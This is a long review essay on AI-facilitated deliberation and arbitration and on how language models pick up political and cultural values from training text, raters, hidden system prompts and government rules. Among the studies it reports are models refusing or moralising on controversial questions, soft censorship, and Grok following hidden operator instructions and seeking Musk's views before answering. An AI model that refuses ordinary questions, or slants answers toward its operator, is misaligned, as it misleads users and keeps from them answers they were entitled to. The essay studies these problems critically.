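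*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that gives the models a larger role. On a public website, AI agents interview their users, then write opinions, draft statements and vote on their behalf, often while the users are away. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. Opinions in a discussion were more alike when agents worked only from what they remembered about their users (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than when they had interviewed the users on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

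Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a subject was replacing the information the agent had about its user. If so, the system loses some of the disagreement before any vote.

### Agreement as the goal

Critics have objected to the machine's purpose as well as its parts. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the design requires deliberation to end in agreement, so a group whose members find their positions irreconcilable counts as a failure. Habermas himself described consensus as "unattainable". Palomo Hernández reads him as saying that people must be open to agreement in order to argue properly, but need not always reach it.

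Palomo Hernández also objects that participants write and vote alone and never have to defend their opinions to one another. They also didn't choose the questions. A language model generated them from the designers' examples, which included whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and the designers removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could bring its own questions to the machine.

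Some of this criticism goes too far. The charge that the machine follows a utilitarian idea of fairness fits its 2022 predecessor, which could maximise average agreement, but not the machine itself, which counts rankings and ignores how strongly people feel. A group statement can also record disagreement. Tessler and colleagues say the output might set out what a group agrees on and where it still differs, as an agenda for later talks. But the designers trained the machine to write statements that people endorse, and people may be less likely to endorse a statement that sets out a conflict sharply than one that smooths it over.

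In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whether it is morally inclusive, and what idea of rationality it assumes. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe worries that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy, which they lose if they cannot contest how the system represents them.

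Both critics identify a value judgement that no voting rule would remove. Carla may think the ban on religious dress is unjust and prefer an honest defeat to a compromise that carries her name. An arbitrator that aims for a common statement has already placed more value on her signature than on her protest. Palomo Hernández cites some political theorists who regard conflict as a permanent part of politics and would not share that aim.

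The designers' best defence is that the machine has an explicit voting rule. Tessler and colleagues call this rule a "transparent lever" because people can see how it combines their preferences and can replace it, for instance with one that amplifies minority voices. A general chatbot asked for a fair summary has no such rule. The designers also report that the simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system.

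Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point to less encouraging evidence from a related system, Generative Social Choice. Participants liked statements written directly by a language model about as much as those from the more elaborate procedure. This weakens the claim that voting rules produce more popular statements, but not the claim that they make the process easier to inspect. A larger problem is that the voting rule controls only the last step. Publishing the Schulze method does not explain why one model wrote those 16 candidates or why another predicted that Carla would dislike them.

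Tessler and colleagues also reply that the statements are proposals people can reject, not binding policies. Revel and Pénigaud take a similar view of all such tools and compare their outputs to a compass, which can help a group find its way but should not dictate the route. This is a good defense of a mediator, but a government that issued the machine's statement as a binding verdict could not use it.

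Zaghouani proposes a design that would give participants more control. The system would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, and anyone could challenge a clause as a misrepresentation. The usual limit would be three challenges per round, with more for people from under-represented groups. Each statement would also have to list any conflicts left unresolved. The design has not been tried yet, so it is unclear whether people would use it.

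### Guarantees for minorities

Chooi and colleagues object that the evidence about minorities in the 2024 experiments holds only on average. The Schulze method guarantees minorities very little protection, because even a slight majority can override them. The researchers propose replacing the method with the proportional veto core, a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin devised in 1981.

Under this rule, a group can block a share of the possible statements in proportion to its size. If 30% of the participants all prefer more than 70% of the available statements to a given statement, that statement cannot win. The rule applies to every possible group, so nobody has to identify the sides in advance, whereas the software behind Community Notes does identify them.

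Carla makes up a third of her group, so she can block the full ban only if she prefers more than two-thirds of the statements to it. She prefers two out of three, which falls just short. If a proposal to postpone the decision is added, and all three people score it at 5, Carla prefers three of the four statements to the full ban. That is 75%, enough to block it. Anna and Ben, who make up two-thirds of the group, can together block both postponement and letting each school decide. Only the ban with exemptions is left. The Schulze method would still choose the full ban.

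Moulin also found a simple way to reach such a result. People take turns striking out the remaining statement they like least. With three people and four statements, one is left, and in this case it is the ban with exemptions, whoever goes first. The product rule chose the same statement, but this method doesn't require anyone to compare Carla's feelings with Anna's.

The guarantee requires giving up the condition that Arrow wanted to keep. Postponement had no chance of winning, yet adding it gave Carla the power to block the full ban. The guarantee therefore depends on which statements are available, and a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of them.

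Chooi and colleagues deal with this by measuring the guarantee against everything the model might write, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. They allow a margin of error, *ε*. When *ε* is 0.1, a group of 30% can block a statement only if it prefers more than 80% of the possible statements, by weight, to that one. Even under this looser standard, 16 random candidates may not be enough, since the chance that none of them qualifies can be as high as 19%.

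Identifying a statement that qualifies is harder than generating one. The researchers' method draws many statements and has randomly chosen people strike them out one at a time. The number of statements needed does not grow with the population, but by their formula it is about 10,800 to be 95% sure of success in the worst case. Nobody would read that many, so a model would again have to predict which ones people would strike out.

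In tests on opinions ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that badly violated the standard. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground usually did well, but did much worse when the model was poorly matched to the population. These results show how each method can fail, but not how often it would fail among real people.

A right to block can also produce a poor outcome. Suppose three people are choosing among four statements. Each person hates a different one of the first three and approves the other two. Nobody approves the fourth, but nobody ranks it last. If each person blocks the statement they hate, the fourth wins. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, found the same flaw in the original veto core. In the version they favour, a group's power to block an option depends on how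 many people approve of that option, and an option also needs majority support. Their method may let several options through, or none, so an arbitrator who has to deliver one verdict would still need another rule.

Generative Social Choice protects minorities differently, by producing a list of statements instead of one. If the list has five statements for 100 people, no group of 20 should all prefer the same missing statement to everything on the list. Revel and Pénigaud wrote in 2025 that it was the only method of this kind with a proven guarantee of representation. The list suits a government that wants to know what its citizens think, but it doesn't tell a school whether the ban applies. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes all these tools as a beginning, with many guarantees still to be worked out.

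Even a perfect veto would protect a minority only against the worst of the available statements. Suppose 30% of the people in a valley hold the river sacred, but nearly every statement the model writes treats it as water to divide. They can block the statements they find most offensive, but those that remain will still divide the river. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model before its makers have trained it to behave like an assistant, or asking a model to write from the viewpoint of randomly chosen participants. The second option would produce statements that treat the river as sacred about as often as people who hold that belief appear in the population, provided the model can write convincingly from their point of view.

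## How language models acquire cultural values

In the Habermas Machine, people vote on the statements that a language model drafts. If a government instead asks a language model to judge a dispute by itself, the model's values go directly into the verdict. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, sometimes with written principles as well. The company that runs the finished model can give it instructions that users don't see, and governments regulate what it may say. Cultural values can enter at any of these points.

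### Training text

People who write in different languages often describe the same events differently. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares articles on Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940. Romanian Wikipedia consistently mentions Soviet deportations, while Russian Wikipedia largely leaves them out. A model trained on both could learn to mention the deportations in Romanian but omit them in Russian. If it arbitrated a dispute over the region, it might start from different facts depending on the language of the question.

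Governments cause some of these differences deliberately. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They searched for documents that shared long runs of words with about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many as come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the matching documents.

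To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to copies of Llama 2, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text. Almost 80% of the time, a copy trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles answered questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

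Commercial models behave as we would expect from this experiment. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question about Chinese politics, asked once in Chinese and once in English, without knowing which answer was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%.

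Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of one language. Where the press had little freedom, models' answers in the local language favoured the government more than their answers in English did. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable. People's tendency to write more kindly about their own country therefore probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, although countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways.

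From freely available text, a model learns something closer to what the institutions that publish the most of it want people to read than to a culture's values. For example, a Chinese farmer in a land dispute with a local official could face an arbitrator that is fluent in the farmer's language but has learned much of its politics from text published by the government that employs the official.

### The people who rate the answers

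Training on ratings teaches a model which answers its raters prefer, so it matters who the raters are. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who described the method in 2022, hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, to rank alternative answers. They trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained the language model to write answers that the second model would score highly.

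In theory, training on raters' preferences can turn a majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer that treats religious dress as a matter of individual rights, and 20% prefer one that treats it as a religious duty. In the usual mathematical model, the first answer's score is higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If the language model originally gave the two answers equally often, the optimal trained model gives the first one with odds of 4^(1/*β*) to 1, where *β* is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model.

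When *β* is 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split of 80 to 20. When *β* is 0.5, the odds in favor of the majority's answer are 16 to 1, so the model gives that answer 94% of the time. When *β* is 0.1, the odds are about a million to one. The engineer who sets *β* therefore determines how often the model gives the minority's answer, though the engineer may think of the choice as a technical one.

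Developers also train models in how to talk about contested subjects. De Keulenaar (2025), in *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, put 526 controversial questions from Reddit to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. When moderation software rated a question as risky, the models tended to refuse it or respond with a moral judgement. They answered merely controversial questions in an inconsistent mixture of tones, and an earlier version of the study noted that a model might not take the same position every time. So whether a model discusses a dispute or rebukes the user may depend on whether the developer's software classes it as controversial or dangerous. Societies classify disputes differently, and asking whether a religious founder behaved justly is ordinary debate in one country and blasphemy in another.

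### Written principles and hidden instructions

Some developers write down the values they want a model to have. The principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and included instructions to avoid answers that a non-Western audience would find offensive. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Teuken, a German model, designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Both developers were open about their values, but a party to a dispute might reasonably question why Apple's terms of service should influence how it is resolved.

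The operator of a model can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that users usually can't see. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI built a chatbot, Grok, into X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, xAI apologised and blamed instructions that included one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

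These changes took effect at once, for every user, without retraining. People noticed them because the results were crude. If an operator told an arbitrator to give slightly more weight to legal title than to long occupation, each verdict might look reasonable, and only the pattern across verdicts would reveal the instruction.

Publishing the prompt helps, but it would not have exposed another of Grok's behaviors. Also in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found nothing in the prompt that told it to do this. xAI later explained that the model, having no opinion of its own, had looked for what the company or Musk might have said so that its answer would match.

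### Government rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. To be neutral, they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order allows partisan judgements that the user asks for or can readily see.

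That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) as guidance on the order. Its version of the neutrality principle omits "such as DEI". Both versions forbid developers to encode partisan judgements *intentionally*, so a developer whose model picked up a slant from training text would not break that part of the rule. This focus on intent is close to what Rawls called neutrality of aim.

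Sellers have to give agencies basic documents about a model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, bias test results, and information about any changes a developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

China's rules are wider in scope and more explicit about values. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines state power or national unity. The official list of these values includes democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. Few people elsewhere would object to most of the words, but the Communist Party decides what they mean. A model that complied with the rules could not decide that a region has the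 right to secede.

The American order covers only the models the government buys, so companies can sell different ones to everyone else. Its stated aim is neutrality, whereas the Chinese rules call for loyalty to a doctrine. But its example of dogma names only one political side's commitments, so companies have a strong hint about which complaints to expect. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

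American officials also disagree about what counts as ideology. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy on this in July 2026. Under the policy, a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model towards undisclosed ideological objectives instead of what users request or reasonably expect. The FTC added that a Colorado law appears to coerce companies into altering their models to advance the state's ideological objectives. Colorado's legislators had passed that law to prevent discrimination by algorithms.

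A government's restrictions may also influence models it does not regulate. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board does not claim that the developers intended this. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses outright, from "soft" censorship, in which it leaves out or plays down important facts. In a dispute with a restrictive government, a citizen could see a refusal to criticise it but would have more trouble detecting soft censorship.

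### Measuring a model's cultural values

Researchers usually measure these values by giving a model a questionnaire that people around the world have already answered. The most popular is the World Values Survey, which has been given to representative samples in 120 countries and territories. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) took ten questions on topics such as religion, trust and abortion from this survey and a related European one. They asked five GPT models to answer them as "an average human being".

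Answers to the ten questions place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The researchers placed the models on the same map and measured how far each was from every country. If a model is at (*x*₁, *y*₁) and a country at (*x*₂, *y*₂), the distance is

√((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²)

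If models and countries are plotted by their cultural values, a model at (2, 1) would be 0.5 from a country at (1.7, 0.6) and 5 from one at (−1, −3). *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the GPT models were all closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought them closer to that country in 71% to 81% of cases.

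Also in 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers to a larger set of survey questions with those of people in many countries. By default, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

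Newer models still show the pattern, including some from outside the West. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) scored how closely six models matched the United States and China. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In English, with no country specified, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.75 for alignment with the United States, and DeepSeek-V3.1, from a Chinese company, scored 76.25. GPT-4 was an exception, fairly neutral between the two countries.

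Placing a country at a single point on a map hides how much its people disagree. Suppose everyone in one country answers 5 on a ten-point scale, while in another half the people answer 1 and half answer 9. A model that always answers 5 matches both averages but resembles nobody in the second country. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) therefore defines cultural alignment as reproducing the whole spread of a population's answers. It also reports that different countries' survey answers are strongly correlated, mostly between 0.7 and 0.95. A correlation of 0.8 between a model and Denmark may therefore look high even if the model matches several other countries nearly as well.

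### What survives the objection to questionnaires

The most damaging criticism of these studies is that models answer questionnaires inconsistently. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, showed that models gave substantially different answers to a political test when the researchers stopped forcing them to pick an option. Paraphrasing the questions and letting the models reply at length also changed the answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan and colleagues, found that results on cultural surveys varied a lot with the format of the questions. A model's alignment with a culture on some values also did not predict its alignment on others.

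Asking more questions helps only partly. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 survey questions where Tao and colleagues used ten. This should average out some quirks of wording, but a bias towards, say, the first option would affect all 101. Stray objects that a model's quiz answers do not show whether talking with it changes anyone's opinions.

These criticisms make it unwise to trust a precise claim, such as that a model is 0.5 units from Sweden, but they weaken comparisons that avoid questionnaires less. Working in the six official languages of the United Nations, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models, as an ordinary user might, to describe 3,991 political figures. Each model then rated, in a separate conversation, how positive its own description was.

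Models from Western countries were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models were relatively favourable to people who supported nationalisation or Russia. The most striking difference between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese was that the American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, but there were only two, both small.

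This is compatible with the finding that DeepSeek gives American answers to surveys, because a model can resemble Americans on trust and religion and still follow Beijing's position on Hong Kong, especially when it answers in Chinese. Developers have strong reason to pay more attention to the topics their governments police.

Waight and colleagues also avoided questionnaires, by using questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Commercial models again answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Random sensitivity to wording would not explain this difference, because it would make such a difference harder to detect.

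### The same question in 112 languages

The broadest comparison of languages so far concerns the war in Ukraine. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement blamed the war on NATO's expansion, and the pro-Ukrainian one blamed it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. The resulting balance, which can range from −100 to 100, is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones.

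| Language of the question | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages, but much more in some than in others. Across 35 countries, the balance of the models' answers in a country's official languages correlated at 0.569 with the share of people there who viewed Russia favourably. Among 41 donor countries, the models leaned more towards Ukraine in the languages of countries that had given it more aid relative to the size of their economies. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may be responsible, but did not trace any particular message from that text to the models' answers.

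Results in a language like Sango may instead reflect a lack of training data. The web contains very little Sango text, so a model may process a statement poorly and give it a middling score. That would pull the balance towards zero whatever Sango speakers think of Russia. A lack of data can't explain the results for Russian and Mandarin, which models handle well.

The language of a question can also affect the facts a model reports. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2024) asked ChatGPT the same questions in different languages about deaths in the Israeli-Palestinian and Turkish-Kurdish conflicts. The Jerusalem Post reported that questions about Israeli airstrikes on Gaza tended to get lower casualty figures in Hebrew than in Arabic. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, so the gap may now be a different size.

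### From opinions to verdicts

A difference in opinion does not always produce a different verdict. The answers of Chupilkin's three models favoured Ukraine overall in all 112 languages, so a verdict that only named the favoured side would be the same in each. The variation in their answers would matter if the verdict depended on degree, such as how much compensation Russia should pay, or if the case were close enough for a small shift to reverse the ruling.

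A more direct way to look for bias in verdicts is to swap the parties' roles and see whether the ruling changes. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does this with pairs of invented conflict scenarios. In one pair, the first scenario has UN monitors reporting that Armenian forces have recruited about 3,500 children under 15 from Azerbaijani communities, and the second swaps the countries and changes nothing else. The model has to classify each act under the law, and it should give both the same classification and severity. A model from the French company Mistral began its two answers almost identically, but its analyses diverged later. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate an unusually large gap, so it is not typical. Still, it shows that comparing only the opening lines of two rulings could miss a bias.

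Telling a model who made a statement can also change how it rates that statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and geopolitics. When the researchers gave no source, the models' ratings were largely similar. When they attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with the statements less, and DeepSeek's model showed the largest drop. This is worrying for arbitration, because an arbitrator normally knows who the parties are. It also shows that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to which party its judgements will favour.

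A model that takes sides in a real dispute may be following a standard that many countries accept. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers on Crimea, the West Bank and Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. On Crimea and the West Bank, the answers favoured one party and matched the position of the United Nations. On Transnistria, which gets much less media coverage, the answer was neutral. Russia would call the answer on Crimea biased, but it would also be objecting to international law as the UN applies it.

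A language model can favor one side of a dispute even when asked to be neutral. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* gave a model conflicting Romanian and Turkish accounts of a battle in 1462 between Vlad the Impaler and the Ottoman sultan. When simply asked for a neutral summary, the model tried to resolve the conflict and often adopted one side's version. These summaries scored 0.47 for neutrality on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model was told to preserve the disagreement, the score was 1.00. The test covered only one battle, and an arbitrator can't always leave a disagreement unresolved, but the wording of an instruction evidently matters a great deal.

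Other studies judge models by the standards of professional peacemakers. Freeman and Bussemaker (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, asked six models for advice on real conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. All six gave advice without the basic checks a human mediator would consider essential. This is evidence of poor mediation, which could harm either side.

*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested whether models recognise coded language and ethnic slurs in conflict scenarios. The best models never failed, while Grok 4 failed 60% of the time. In a conversation about aid for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, Grok described the group's name for itself as a point of contention, which is how Myanmar's government sees it. An arbitrator that described the name this way would already have accepted part of the government's case.

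People already ask Grok to judge disputed claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) studies threads on X in which someone tags Grok under another person's post. The request is almost always just "is this true?", so the researchers have to infer the user's view of the post from the post itself. They sort Grok's replies by whether it affirms the claim, rejects it, gives a mixed answer or avoids the question. Most of these users seem to want a ruling on a fact. But political posts often mix facts with judgements, and the question doesn't specify which part to rule on or how much evidence to require, so the model's training and hidden instructions have to determine both.

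Some products can avoid choosing a single answer by giving different people different ones. Google Maps, as Stray points out, shows different borders depending on the country the user is in. An arbitrator can't do this because both parties must accept the same ruling. If a model favours Armenia when it works in Armenian and Azerbaijan when it works in Azerbaijani, the choice of working language could decide the case.

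## How far careful design reduces bias

Defenders of algorithmic arbitration accept that values can enter through training text, raters and hidden instructions, but argue that designers can find and correct many of the resulting biases. An auditor can rerun a case with the parties' names swapped, as often as necessary, to see whether the algorithm's decision changes, which is impossible with a human judge who remembers the first hearing.

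### The case for principled design

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues for auditing algorithms. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race can give another reason, and may even believe it. Whoever builds an algorithm has to choose the data it learns from and specify what it should predict, and an auditor can examine those choices afterwards. The auditor can also change one fact about a case and see whether the result changes. The paper adds that this works only if the law makes companies keep the records and open them to inspection.

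Suppose an auditor runs 500 land disputes through an algorithm, then runs them again with the parties' ethnic names swapped. If a different claim wins in 30 cases, and the algorithm otherwise gives consistent answers, the names change the outcome in 6% of the disputes. The designer can remove the names from the files, repeat the test and check whether the figure falls to zero.

Reducing bias is worthwhile even if complete neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues take from Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Even if the weight *w* in the river case is a value judgement, an algorithm with one bias may still be better than one with ten.

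Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said at a Brookings Institution panel that conscious development could produce an algorithm without biases, according to MeriTalk. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings disagreed, saying that developers bring their own values, norms and assumptions to their work, so bias is "inherently baked into the system".

Turner Lee explains how bias enters an algorithm, but not why it would be impossible to remove. Her proposals, which included more diverse development teams and a rating scheme like the one for energy-efficient appliances, depend on developers being able to remove some of it. Atkinson is right to compare algorithms with people rather than with perfection. He cited studies in which people got police line-ups right only 60% of the time, while the best facial recognition had an error rate of 1%. But developers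 can count facial recognition errors because a face either matches or it doesn't, and nobody can count errors that way when the task is to divide a river fairly.

The designer of a formula can at least publish it in full. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of principles, so auditors have to judge the model mainly by its answers.

### The same request from opposite sides

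Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses paired prompts. One prompt might ask for a defence of the Democrats' health policy and the other for a defence of the Republicans'. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Another copy of its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the responses. A pair counts as even-handed if both responses show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

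In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was testing its own models, but two rival models scored slightly higher, and it published the prompts so that others could repeat the test. The ranking is still rough, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt, and it found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

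As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the pairs, and it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response was polite but said only that the issue was complex, or in which both responses helped but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude graded such pairs as failures. The choice of grader therefore partly decided whether fairness requires courtesy to each side or equally good advocacy for each.

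A pair of responses can also pass the test when both share an assumption. Two equally good essays for and against a ban on religious dress might both treat the issue as one of individual rights and leave out the view of a parent who considers such dress a religious duty. The test only compares the two responses, so it cannot detect a view that is missing from both.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. OpenAI looks for five faults:

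- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

In OpenAI's evaluation, a version of GPT-5 scores each response from 0 for no bias to 1 for extreme bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded questions produced more bias than neutral ones, especially when they came from the liberal side. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate what it meant by objectivity did not score zero.

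OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This is reassuring about ordinary use but is weak evidence about arbitration, because most people who use ChatGPT are not asking about politics, while an arbitrator of political disputes would handle only political questions. If one response in 1,000 were political, biased responses could make up 0.01% of the total and still be 10% of the political ones.

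Later results suggest that models have held steady more than they have improved. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 performed much like its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported mixed results on a wider group of safety tests that includes political bias, although the decline it described concerned harmful requests. The best models had already scored above 94% on the 2025 test, which leaves little room for higher scores.

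### Asking readers instead

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers for partisan slant, without showing them the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 such evaluations, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford GSB, people perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

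Perceptions of slant are usually weak evidence of actual slant, because people with strong opinions tend to think that even-handed coverage is biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. It can explain why Republicans saw a lean towards Democrats, but not why many Democrats saw the same lean.

The researchers then told the models to answer neutrally. This significantly reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The instruction seems to have worked by making the models use more ambivalent language. That may improve a chatbot, but an arbitrator has to decide which province gets the river.

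Westwood and his co-authors also found that language models are poor at predicting whether people will see another model's answer as biased, which is a problem for tests that use a model as the grader. Claude and GPT-5 may agree so often partly because they learned from similar text, in which case their agreement shows consistency more than accuracy. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that better tools are needed because technology executives otherwise decide their models' ideological direction themselves.

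### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques and judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear, fair to all viewpoints, and respectful of the user's control. None meets all five standards.

| Technique | What it involves | Standards it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts instead of an answer | Clarity, user control |
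| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Answering, and labelling the answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Giving the same answer whoever asks | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Publishing the system's known biases | Safety, fairness |
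| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

Several of these approaches are useless to an arbitrator. Refusal and avoidance leave the dispute unresolved, and an arbitrator practicing reflective neutrality would tell each province that it had won. Diversity helps only if the parties can agree on which system to use.

Uniform neutrality suits arbitration much better than it suits a personal assistant, because a party has no right to a verdict that fits its own tastes. It would also address one of the worst problems with language models, which is that a ruling can depend on the language of the question. A designer could submit each case in both parties' languages and withhold any ruling that differed between them. But a model that always sided with Armenia would pass this test, because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, a uniform answer can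 still be biased.

Transparency does not remove bias by itself, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can sway even people who know about the bias. They still propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy, with separate labels for different countries and languages. Parties to a dispute could use these labels to reject an arbitrator before the case begins.

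Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques four models used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. For questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers decided that a model should answer directly rather than balance different views. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several views 68.8% of the time.

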